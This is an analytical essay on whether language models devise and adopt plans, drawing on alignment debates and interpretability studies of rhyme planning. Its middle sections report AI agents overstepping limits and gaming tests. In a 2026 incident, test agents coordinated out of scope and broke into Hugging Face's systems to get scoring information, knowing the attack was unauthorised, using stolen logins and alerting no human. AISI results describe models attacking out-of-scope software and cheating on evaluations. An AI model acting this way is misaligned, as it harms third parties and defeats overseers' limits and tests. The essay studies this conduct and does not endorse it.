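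An attack plan can be shortened in the same way. "Enter W, look around and find a way to D" is sound advice for the company's network and nearly any other, because whoever follows it has to make all the choices. So when someone reports that a model wrote a working plan, it is worth checking how many of those choices are written into it. The four-step plan does well by this standard because it specifies that the intruder has to open D from A.

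### When the selecting happened

In a written conversation in September 2021, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is likely to be, discussed many of the same points. Yudkowsky gives the example of a person who gets food in one environment and gets it again when put in a different one. Because she gets food from different starting points, he infers that something inside her is in effect searching for movements that end in food. He calls this consequentialism, meaning roughly that a system produces its outputs because of what they lead to.

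He considers a book of regulations as the alternative. Even a simple goal can require complicated behaviour in a complicated world, so an effective rulebook would need a vast number of rules of the form "if you observe this, do that". The same reasoning applies to a model given a hundred networks with different rules about keys. If all its plans work, they must differ from one another in exactly the ways the networks require.

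But Yudkowsky also describes a case where the selection is finished before the action starts. Cats catch mice in all sorts of surroundings, though he knows of no good evidence that they imagine several plans and compare them. When a cat misses, its brain makes many small adjustments, and the cat acts on the adjusted patterns next time. These patterns all lead towards the mouse because the cat's past failures and successes shaped them.

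Reinforcement learning could give a language model similar habits, which are reliable only for the kind of problem that shaped them. Yudkowsky remarks that no animal has ever made itself iron claws, although they would presumably be useful.

Changing the target's rules helps distinguish such a habit from devising a plan. Suppose two networks are identical except that D accepts K from W in one and refuses it in the other. Training can't settle which plan is right before the model reads the rule. If the model writes the direct plan for the permissive network and the plan through A for the strict one, it did at least the last part of the selecting after it read the description.

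With a single rule, the model may only have learned that a sentence about refused keys tends to go with a detour. Thirty yes-or-no rules allow about a billion possible networks, but thirty separate associations would still be enough if each rule affected only its own part of the plan. If the rules interact, so that the right response to one depends on several others, the model has to work out what each step makes possible later, which is devising a plan in the full sense. The difference between separate and interacting rules may help to explain why the models that Corrêa and colleagues tested did better at collecting spanners than at Sokoban.

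Yudkowsky did not think the language models of 2021 were much good at this. He described GPT-3 as an interaction between a great many memorised shallow patterns, and suggested confirming such a diagnosis by showing a model something slightly outside its training data and watching it fail. He would have liked to predict that a model could learn to multiply 27 by 18 and still be unable to give the area of a rectangle with those sides, but he was less sure after seeing Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, which convinced him that the two abilities were close together.

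He also conceded that a system might prove a hard theorem by combining a huge stock of shallow patterns with a deep search, without understanding mathematics as people do. This is a significant concession about understanding, but it barely weakens the argument about planning. A system that searched like this would still be devising its proofs, because it would be rejecting attempts that fail.

### Predicting a report is harder than writing it

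In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky argues that predicting text can require abilities that its writers lacked. He therefore rejects a common argument that models can only recombine because developers train them to predict what people have written. He supposes that somewhere on the internet there is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes. Whoever wrote the list only had to multiply, but a system that has to predict the primes given only the product must factor it, which is far harder than multiplying when the primes are large. Likewise, scientists who write up an experiment report what happened, while a system that predicts their results section has to anticipate it.

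Yudkowsky concludes that the task developers train these models on is harder than being a human, although he grants that GPT-4 was still less intelligent than people in many ways.

An account of a break-in can be harder to predict than to write. Suppose an intruder tries a key on a database, is refused, and gets in through another machine. The person who describes this afterward already knows how it ended. A model predicting her account line by line scores better if it anticipates the refusal before reaching it, and one way to do that is to learn how such systems respond to keys. So training on next-token prediction does not by itself limit a model to recombining text it has seen.

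This doesn't show that any model has learned to do better. A commenter on the essay pointed out that what training would reward in an ideal predictor tells us little about what a limited one learns. A real model has limited capacity, and it won't learn to make the hardest predictions if easier improvements are available. For example, no language model has learned to factor very large numbers, even though doing so would make a list of them easier to predict. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant only to rebut the idea that training on human text limits how capable a model can become.

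Another reader mentioned asking GPT to hash a word, or convert it into a fixed-length string of characters by an exact calculation. The model produced a string with the right length and the right kind of characters, but it was the wrong hash. The direct plan for the company's network fails in a similar way, because it has the form of a correct answer but was produced without the calculation needed to make it correct.

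### Does a simulated planner plan?

Zack M. Davis, who writes about AI alignment, published a dialogue in October 2023 between an optimist called Simplicia and a pessimist called Doomimir. Simplicia has a transcript in which GPT-4 plays a helpful assistant and agrees to let its user shut it down. Doomimir dismisses this as role play and says the same model could as easily claim to be a cat or a rock. Simplicia accepts that the assistant is a simulation, but replies that "a simulation of an agent is an agent".

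She defends this by pointing to the tasks models complete, which she thinks they do by generalising from the reasoning steps that people wrote down. One of her examples is SayCan, a system in which a language model turns "I spilled something; can you help?" into steps a robot can carry out, starting with finding a sponge.

Whether Simplicia is right depends on what the model simulates. A simulated storm gets nobody wet, but a simulated calculator produces real sums, and a plan is like a sum in this respect. If a model simulates a penetration tester well enough for the character to discover the way through A, the model has discovered it too. An actor can play a chess champion without finding good moves, but if he has to beat a strong opponent on stage, he or someone else has to find them.

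Doomimir answers with a story about an intelligent alien whose captors force her to learn lines and dance steps for a play. If the director is worried that she will rebel after the show, it won't help to tell him that her character is obedient. The story is about what the actress wants, so it bears on whether a model has adopted a plan, but it gives no reason to doubt that the model devised one. An alien who improvised a workable escape plan on stage would have devised it even if she had no intention of leaving. Doomimir himself describes an intelligent agent as merely a physical system that computes plans.

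His better objection is that nobody knows what kind of cognition happens inside the model. Similarly, the audience can't tell whether the actress worked out the escape plan herself or is reciting someone else's.

### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block took that possibility to its extreme in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He sets out the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave exactly alike, whatever anyone said to them, and only one of them might be intelligent. His example is a machine that answers questions as an intelligent person would, but does so by looking up replies that people prepared in advance.

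An attack planner could work like this too, using a table that lists every possible network next to a plan that works on it. The machine would find the row for the company's network and print the plan through A. It would do equally well on a network that nobody has built yet, and it would never work out what any step does. If such a machine is possible, producing a working plan doesn't strictly prove that a system devised it.

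In *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008), Yudkowsky describes a program that needs the product of any two numbers from 1 to 100. It can multiply them each time, or it can store all 10,000 answers in a lookup table and never multiply again. He complains that philosophers who imagine a giant table doing the work of a whole brain don't explain where the table came from. A table full of correct answers is extremely unlikely to arise by accident. Whoever filled in the table of attack plans selected them, so the table fits the claim that something selected the plan. But the selection can happen long before anyone asks for the plan, and somewhere other than where the plan is output.

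A complete table is also far too big for a language model. If any of the 2.3 × 10²² sequences in the 32-step attack could be the one that works, depending on the network, the table would need at least that many rows. At ten bytes a row, it would take more than a hundred billion times as much storage as a model with a trillion two-byte parameters. People could have written down at most a tiny fraction of it for a model to learn from.

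The table is too large for a model to store a whole plan for every network, but a model could store something shorter. A multiplication routine can replace 10,000 stored products with a few lines of code because it computes each product. A model that compressed the table of plans without losing accuracy would similarly have to work out much of each plan when asked. But a model could also compress the table less accurately, by keeping a few rough rules, such as "Use the key on the thing you came for", that suit most networks and fail on unusual ones. This is the version of the recombination view that Block's example doesn't rule out, and it implies that a model's plans will fail mainly where a target departs from the usual pattern.

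For a familiar target, the table needs only one row. If thousands of companies run the same product with the same settings, and someone has published a plan that works on it, a model can reproduce that plan without considering what any step does. The plan's success is then no evidence that the model can devise one. This is true even of long plans, because copying 32 steps is hardly harder than copying four.

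The same written plan can therefore be strong evidence that the model devised it or no evidence at all, depending on what the model has read, which outsiders rarely know. Renaming the machine or changing the database's address doesn't make a target unfamiliar. The target has to differ in a way that makes the remembered plan fail, which is why plans that exploit weaknesses nobody had described are much more informative than plans that exploit well-known ones.

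### Why a chess program isn't a burglar

Ngo objected to the oracle argument in the comments under *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*. He proposed replacing "cure cancer" throughout the post with other tasks, ranging from beating a grandmaster at chess, through solving the Riemann hypothesis and founding a billion-dollar company, to taking over the galaxy. The argument keeps the same structure, but it clearly fails for chess, since programs have been beating grandmasters for decades without becoming dangerous agents. He was willing to suppose that it held for taking over the galaxy, but its defenders would then have to explain why curing cancer is more like that than like winning at chess.

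Several people replied that chess is a special case because programmers can specify all the legal moves, so the program can't consider anything else. A more general system told to win might consider drugging the grandmaster. Ngo agreed that highly agentic systems would do these tasks better. But he claimed that a system can do a task very well without being highly agentic, so we shouldn't be confident that selecting for good performance will produce a highly agentic system.

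His objection is a good one against inferring that a system is a dangerous agent because it finds plans, but it doesn't count against the claim that a system which finds working plans is devising them. Chess programs do search through possible moves and evaluate the consequences, as another reply pointed out. They are about the clearest example of devising a plan without adopting it. A typical program works out a promising line of play, makes the first move and calculates again after its opponent has answered. It isn't committed to the rest of the line in the way that Bratman's customer is committed to buying her book.

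Yudkowsky thinks people make too much of the distinction between describing a plan and executing it. He and Ngo discussed a planner that only writes plans for people to look at, and Ngo suggested giving it hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky replied that the same planner, given the real world instead and otherwise unchanged, would be as dangerous as the system Ngo was contrasting it with. Nate Soares, who was moderating, expected some listeners to protest that describing a plan is different from executing it. Yudkowsky agreed that they differ, but said the planner was "only one line of outer shell command away" from executing its plans.

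He is right that the gap is easy to close, and this matters a great deal to the company, because anyone who follows the plan through A can open the database. But adding that line of code changes what the system does. Until someone adds it, a sentence such as "next I will open A" is only more plan text. A reader made a similar complaint about Simplicia's transcript, that asking a model whether it would accept being shut down is not the same as trying to shut it down.

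## The case that the model plays a character who plans

In February 2023 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*, spent two hours talking to the chatbot that Microsoft had just added to its search engine, Bing. He asked about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the side of themselves that people try to hide. The chatbot replied with fantasies that included hacking computers and spreading misinformation, and it later told Roose that it loved him.

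Readers could take the conversation as fiction, because Roose had invited the chatbot to imagine a dark side and its training data contained plenty of stories in which a machine turns out to have one. They could also take it as a warning, because a system that writes about wanting to hack computers might try it once somebody gives it the tools. The chatbot could search the web but had no means of breaking into anything, so nobody could tell from the conversation which reading was right.

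It named things it would like to do but gave no steps, so it hadn't even written the text of a plan. But the same two readings are possible when a model writes a complete plan and adds "I will now open A". Even if the model devised the plan, there may be nothing that intends to carry it out.

### The simulator and its characters

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) presents a careful version of the fiction reading. It builds on *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by a writer known as Janus, and distinguishes the simulator, which generates text, from the simulacra, the characters who appear in that text. The simulator is the language model together with the software that picks tokens from its probabilities. The simulacra exist only while it runs. Janus compares the model to the laws of physics. A fox that obeys those laws can want a chicken without the laws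 wanting anything.

A chatbot conversation starts with hidden text that describes a helpful assistant and usually includes sample dialogue. The model continues that text, and the most likely continuation is whatever such an assistant would say next. Each new message adds to the description and can override it, so the model may end up playing a character its developers never intended. Shanahan and colleagues explain Bing's behaviour this way. The rejected lover and the machine that attacks people to protect itself are both stock characters in the training data.

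They think "actor" is slightly the wrong word, because an actor studies one part in advance. Their example is a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot is supposed to think of an object for the user to guess. A person would pick an object and stick to it, but the model only produces answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, because it never had a particular one in mind. They argue that, in the same way, the model could be playing any of a range of characters, and that this range narrows as the conversation goes on.

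A model can "have a plan" in this thin sense too. Suppose the company asks the model whether it knows a way into D, and the model says it knows one that takes four steps. If regenerating the next reply sometimes yields a different four-step plan, the model had not settled on a plan when it gave the first answer. Shanahan and colleagues admit in a footnote that this is easy to fix, for example by having the model record its object in a monologue hidden from the user. An agent that writes a plan at the start of its record has done much the same thing, so the twenty-questions argument has less force against agents than against the chatbots of 2023.

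They ascribe no goals to the simulator because the goals change with the character it plays. The same model will write the burglar, the guard and the detective, and nothing suggests that it writes them all to serve an aim of its own. When users coax threats out of a chatbot, they learn that the model can play an unpleasant character, which is unsurprising in a system trained on a wide range of human behaviour. On this view, the threats don't reveal a real speaker behind the character, because it is "role-play all the way down".

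Shanahan and colleagues hold that the simulator can do at least as much as all its characters combined, so they can accept that a model devises plans and still deny that it adopts any.

Their argument shows that a character's goals are poor evidence of a goal behind the character, but it doesn't show that no such goal exists. They also say they focus on the base model, which has learned only to continue text and has not yet had any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever conduct scored well, whichever character the model was playing, so it could leave the model with tendencies that show up in all its characters. The agents that attacked computer systems in 2026 had had a great deal of reinforcement learning.

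### When the character has tools

A chatbot's role play can affect the world through its user or through tools such as email. Shanahan and colleagues concede that once it does, the difference between a system that merely plays at acting for itself and one that really does so "starts to look a little moot".

Whether the model or its character is planning makes no difference to the company, whose database is open either way, but it matters for predicting what an agent will do next. An actor who plays a thief stops stealing when the play ends, and can play a policeman the following week. If an agent's commitment belongs to a role, changing the scenario should change its behavior, and a new opening text might be enough. If the commitment comes from a tendency that training built into the model, it should carry over from one scenario to another.

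We need a way to tell whether an agent has adopted a plan before we can ask which of these is true of real agents. On Bratman's account, adopting a plan gives an agent further problems to solve and rules out some options, which suggests looking for those two effects.

Persistence is the easiest sign of planning to observe and the least informative. An agent runs in a loop, so it continues until someone stops it or its budget runs out. Even a program that tries the same password forever is persistent without planning anything.

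The evidence of planning is stronger if the agent repairs its plan after a failure, keeping the goal and changing the means. When D rejects the key from W, an agent that has adopted the plan of reaching D should treat the rejection as a problem to solve. It should also drop a step once it no longer serves the goal, which a fixed routine would not do. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes models that tested hypotheses and repaired their own tools.

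Steps that nobody requested are stronger evidence of planning, because the agent can't simply be following instructions. If the company asks only whether D is reachable, and the agent also leaves notes so that another agent can continue after it stops, the notes serve a purpose the company didn't ask for. They may still come from habit, if training rewarded agents for leaving them.

A well-written thief in a novel also persists, improvises and takes precautions, so these signs can't rule out role play. But they can show that the agent's conduct has the pattern of a commitment, which is all that adopting a plan requires on an account like Bratman's.

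### The attack on Hugging Face

The most extensive public evidence comes from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given security flaw into a working attack. Each agent had to attack a practice target and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack succeeded. It was told to use one particular flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet.

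Instead, some of them found each other and set up a message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest outside account. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine learning models and datasets, and between 11 and 13 July the agents got into parts of its production systems. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

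In an early account of the attack, Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was only completing a task. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis of the attack, told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously.

METR's findings support the part about completing a task. Many of the ExploitGym tasks turned out to be impossible, and agents given one looked for a way to pass anyway. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents hoped that Hugging Face held information about how the test was scored. METR had AI agents label the reasons that appeared in the reasoning text of 100 attackers who joined during the busiest hour,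 allowing several reasons per attacker.

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents, of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the test's target | 25 |
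| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR did not have time to check these labels in detail. It adds that agents often joined the attack without a clear idea of how it would help, hoping to find something useful, which falls short of a worked-out plan. Many agents seem to have adopted a shared project first and then looked for their own part in it.

The agents already had a way to produce the right flag for any task. But they concluded from the published paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way, so hundreds of them spent days trying to get around this check. OpenAI was running no such check, and the agents could have submitted the flags and received full marks. To explain why they spent days on this, we have to mention the false assumption in their reasoning text, as we would if we were explaining a person's plan.

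But role play can account for false beliefs. Shanahan and colleagues describe a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, so it names France as the champion. It behaves like someone with an honest but outdated belief, and they think this is because it is playing a knowledgeable person from an earlier year.

The attack shows signs of an adopted plan. OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up on a task, and that agents could be more likely to join the board when their tasks were harder and when they reasoned more. Agents also tried other methods when one failed. On 10 July they were still asking Hugging Face users for access to private datasets, which a few agents got, and the break-in began the next morning.

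The agent that had organised much of the earlier work also seems to have dropped the attack once it no longer served the agent's goal. It had assigned other agents to find out whether Hugging Face's systems were connected to the targets in the test, and they found no connection. METR notes that the agent's transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget.

The agents also took steps that no human had requested. Some whose budgets were nearly spent passed their notes to others. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, because the results might help the rest. One agent agreed to run such an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its word. In its reasoning text, the first agent weighed a gut feeling that it shouldn't waste its remaining budget against "continuity and fairness", and concluded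 "We'll honor." METR isn't sure that it went through with the experiment. Still, this is close to what Bratman meant by the stability of a plan, including the reconsideration partway through.

### What the agents wrote about scope

The reasoning text contradicts the idea that the agents didn't know they were hacking. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR searched for such statements in samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, a small number compared with the 700 attackers, and found that agents often described what they or others were doing as unintended. It found no case in which an agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the assignment.

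Doubts rarely stopped agents from joining the attack. METR gives no percentage for this, but over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in. The rest stayed out, though not necessarily because of doubts. One agent described the activity as malicious and decided to avoid it. Another refrained from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines on ethical grounds but went on using stolen login details. A third noted that the attack was out of scope, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

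No agent tried to alert a human. A search of all the roughly 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it.

In one episode, an agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for consent. A second agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), although both were using a system that agents had broken into. The first agent's reasoning then listed the veto as a reason not to send the email, and METR thinks it complied. So a written objection could rule out an option, which is one function of an adopted plan, but objections to the attack as a whole mostly had no such effect.

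### The hacker's part

A sceptic can reply that OpenAI gave these models the role of hackers by setting them a hacking test with their usual safeguards off. A model asked to continue the record of a hacking contest will write what a resourceful hacker does next. Once an agent found the board, its record also filled with messages from other agents organising an attack, and joining in was the natural way to continue.

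Instructions sometimes explicitly give the model a character to play. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found agents going beyond their permitted targets in an evaluation that began on 25 July. OpenAI reports that the instructions told the agents to act as cybersecurity experts in a hacking exercise, identified the networks that were in scope, and named several systems that were not. Of the 19 events AISI identified, two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another laboratory's models. AISI interpreted the events cautiously and called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new".

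OpenAI's own experiments give the role-play view some support. After the attack, the company built an evaluation of how often a model compromises systems outside the scope of an ExploitGym task. In preliminary runs, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's public products instead of the plainer research set-up. If the model is playing a character, we would expect its conduct to depend heavily on the setting. The result is strong evidence against the idea that the model wants to break into things and will do so in any setting. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the July agents had adopted a plan, because people also drop plans, or never form them, when someone sets clear limits and watches the work.

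However, playing the part of a hacker doesn't explain what happened in May, when there was no hacking test. OpenAI's report describes a training task in which an agent had to complete a spreadsheet and needed linked files, but had no internet access to fetch them. After reasoning about this for a long time, it tried to break through the block. Four days later, an agent that needed a protein database left a note asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. OpenAI found that this kind of unauthorised probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that it sometimes earned a reward.

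This suggests that the model formed a habit in training of looking for another route when the intended one is closed, whatever the task. Other tests also point towards training. The Decoder reports that AISI measured how often models tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations, with rates ranging from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability, and attributed much of the difference in rates to how developers had trained the models. It also noted that "cheating" need not imply an intention to deceive.

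A trained habit can give a model a goal but leave it to work out the plan as it goes. Some agents had already used exposed login details on Hugging Face's website in May, but to get into its production systems in July, the agents also had to use flaws they discovered along the way. Training therefore explains why the agents kept looking for a way round better than it explains how they chose their steps.

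### Whether the reasoning text explains the conduct

Most of the evidence about scope and purpose comes from what the agents wrote before acting, and Kambhampati's group has shown that such text can be wrong or irrelevant without affecting the answer. A sentence about ethics followed by "we should continue" might mean that the model weighed an ethical concern and overrode it, or the model might have written it because stories about hackers often contain a moment of hesitation. AISI also found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their chain of thought, so an agent's silence doesn't show that it was unaware of what it was doing.

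One could test the sentence about scope by deleting it, as suggested earlier for written plans. METR could not do this with the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the attack and restricted access. Evidence from a model's internal states might also help, since it doesn't depend on what the model writes.

The message board provides a rough substitute. On 11 July, after one agent showed that a way into Hugging Face existed, participation rose rapidly from about 20% of the agents on the board to more than 90%. A written message evidently changed what hundreds of agents did next. This makes it more plausible that the agents' own reasoning also affected what they did, but it can't establish that any particular sentence mattered.

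In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at AISI, warned that research on whether AI systems scheme, or covertly pursue goals of their own, could repeat the mistakes of the 1970s attempts to teach apes language. The ape researchers read too much humanity into their animals, relied on striking anecdotes and lacked a clear theory of what would count as success. An agent that resolves to honour its promise is the sort of anecdote Summerfield and colleagues had in mind. The same caution applies to the quotations above, which METR chose from transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens.

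METR could not read all of those itself, so it delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that this model tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and couldn't rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading. The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the descriptions of motives. The comparison between OpenAI's two set-ups is better evidence about commitment than any quotation, because the set-ups differ in only one thing and the comparison measures what the agents do.

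### Attacks nobody requested

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the results of comparisons of this kind that AISI made across models in September 2026. AISI gave OpenAI's models a simulated security test and counted how often they attacked software outside the test's scope by inserting harmful code into projects that other people rely on. The targets were simulated, and OpenAI's filters against such activity were off.

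| Model | Runs with a completed attack outside the scope |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | none |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

All three models faced a security test, so being invited to attack can't explain the differences between them. Vague instructions aren't the whole explanation either, because GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. But the 29.2% rate means that the model completed no such attack in about seven runs out of ten, so whatever produces this conduct is far from a fixed purpose.

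GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply saying to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. To ask permission, an agent must already have settled on a possible next step and registered that the step may be forbidden. It therefore has a plan in view, even though a model playing a conscientious assistant might ask only as a matter of form. The remaining question is how much it would take to make the agent give up the plan, and an ambiguous automated reply was sometimes not enough.

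AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of these results. The model may have noticed signs that its surroundings were artificial and behaved differently because of them. If so, it may have been acting more like an officer in a war game, who can sink a fleet on a map without planning to sink a real one. This explanation fits the July attack less well, because one agent described what it had found as "a massive real HF security breach artifact", briefly considered notifying someone, and decided that there was no user to notify.

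## Whether plans and models of the world can be found inside a language model

Two models that write the same plan through A may have arrived at it differently, and their reasoning text doesn't reliably show which of them worked it out. Researchers can also examine the models' computation. As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and the model's later output depends on them. If a model keeps track of where an intruder is on the company's network, that information must be somewhere in its activations.

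### Reading the activity and changing it

One way to look for it is to train a probe, a simple program that predicts a fact from the activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents the fact that the intruder holds the key K. She runs the model on a few thousand accounts of break-ins, records the activations at a chosen layer and token, and labels each recording according to whether the intruder has K at that point. She trains the probe to predict the label from the activations, then tests it on accounts it hasn't seen. If it predicts well, the activations contain the information.

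A probe may find information in a model that the model doesn't use. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, describe a model that can only write 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output many steps ahead, but counting in twos doesn't require planning.

To test whether the model uses information found in its activations, a researcher has to change the activations. In activation patching, she runs the model on two stories, one in which the intruder has taken key K and one in which he hasn't, and copies activations from the first run into the second. If the model now writes as though the intruder had the key, the copied activations affect what it writes. In a variant called steering, she takes the average difference in activations between the two kinds of story and adds it to the model's activations.

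A 2026 essay, *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me*, shows how much the results of the two methods can differ. It describes a model with 599,296 parameters, very small by current standards, trained to add three-digit numbers. Probes read the digits of the answer perfectly before the model wrote them, and read the carries almost perfectly. Transplanting activity from one sum to another changed the answer as predicted for some parts of the model, but other parts that had looked convincing on the examples used to find them failed on new examples. The essay notes that a thermometer contains information about the temperature without causing the weather. Addition is an easy case, because the researcher always knows the correct carry.

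Large models show the same gap. In 2025 Dong, Zhou and colleagues reported in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* that probes could predict the length of an answer, or which character a story would feature, before the model had written anything, and they called this planning. Hanna and Ameisen tested a case like this by asking models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces a new animal. Probes predicted the animal fairly well in some models. But when they replaced the activity at the end of the prompt with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal, fewer than 10% of the continuations switched to that animal, and most kept the original one.

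They suspect that the models hadn't selected an animal, because a sentence about "a small, curious fox" could be about nearly any creature until its last word. They also say the information might be stored in several places, in which case changing only one would not be enough.

The same doubt applies to *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (Yan, Zhu and Sanborn, 2026). Yan and colleagues had two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters write 60 guesses at people's heights, one after another. The models' activity predicted the next few numbers much better than distant ones, and the predictions improved as the list grew. They think this happened because the models were settling into a plan, but a list also becomes easier to predict when it falls into a pattern, and they only read the activity without altering it.

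### Choosing a rhyme in advance

The best-known evidence that a language model plans ahead comes from a couplet completed by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude by approximating it with a second model made of 30 million "features", many of which respond to a single recognisable idea, such as rabbits. They gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it replied "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

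Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Claude tended to end the line with "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it. The same change at other tokens had no effect. They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. For example, after a first line about the moon's gentle light, injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

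This resembles the planner that worked backwards from D, though on a tiny scale, because the intended ending affects the choice of earlier steps. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Either Claude doesn't always plan, or they didn't find the features for some of its plans. They say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

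In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used a method that needs less computation on 23 models that anyone can download, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They collected 105 first lines for each of ten rhymes and used 85 of these to compute the average difference in the model's activity between lines with different endings, such as "-ing" and "-ight". They then multiplied that difference by 1.5 and added it to the activity at a single token at the end of a new first line. For nearly all the models, the second line took the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed.

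They also checked whether the rest of the line had adapted. They removed the last word of the second line and had the model fill the gap without seeing the first line. The model filled in the new rhyme for steered lines about as often as it filled in the original rhyme for ordinary lines. In one case, the model had continued a line beginning "Soaring above" with "where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it continued with "bathed in a golden light", where few words other than "light" would fit at the end. Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal and starts at a billion parameters.

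*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) reached a different conclusion about Google's Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. The model answered the carrot line with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The researchers looked for internal features that passed two tests. First, the feature had to stand for a word that the model would write later. Second, suppressing the feature early had to change the next word, change something in between and make the later word disappear. No feature passed both. The features for "habit" mattered only at the end, when cues about sound and about compulsion ("had to grab") combined to produce the word, which the researchers call improvisation.

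### Why the studies disagree

The papers disagree partly because Maar and colleagues tested whether a model plans a rhyme, while Nainani and colleagues tested whether it plans a particular word. A model might favour phrases that suit an "-ight" ending long before it selects "light", and it would then pass the first test and fail the second. Maar and colleagues also averaged over a thousand couplets for each rhyme, which can reveal a weak tendency that a close examination of a few poems would miss. The features that Nainani and colleagues used capture only part of what happens inside the model, so their test may have missed a plan.

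It also matters where the researchers intervene. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used probes to detect the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest models of three families. They then replaced the activity with activity from a line with a different rhyme, either at the last word of the first line or at the line break after it. The table shows how many of 100 second lines took the new rhyme in each case when they replaced the activity at all layers.

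| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. The other models kept using the rhyming word itself, even though a probe could find the rhyme at the line break in some of them. Size can't be the whole explanation, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B. Maar and colleagues' results fit these findings fairly well, because steering at the line break had a marked effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B.

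A change in the last word of a line is weaker evidence of planning than it looks. Changing a model's activity at "fright" to resemble its activity at "fear" is close to changing the word in the prompt, and any model that can rhyme would then write a different ending. Maar and colleagues have better evidence, which is that the middle of the line changed too. But Hanna and Ameisen didn't find similar evidence in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. When they steered a model towards a new rhyme, it produced that rhyme equally often after the original words and after the words it had written under steering. So the new words didn't prepare for the new rhyme any better than the old ones had, although there were slight signs of this in the largest models. The tests differ, though, because Hanna and Ameisen kept steering while the model completed the line, and strong steering towards a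 rhyme could hide a small contribution from the words before it.

A model can write a correct plan without planning ahead if it looks back at each requirement when it becomes relevant. On the company's network, it could write "enter W" and "take K" out of habit, then look back at the description, find that D rejects K from W, and write "open A" next. This would fail where an early step rules out a later one, as a careless push does in Sokoban, because the model would have written the mistake before the requirement became relevant.

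### Planning in code and grammar

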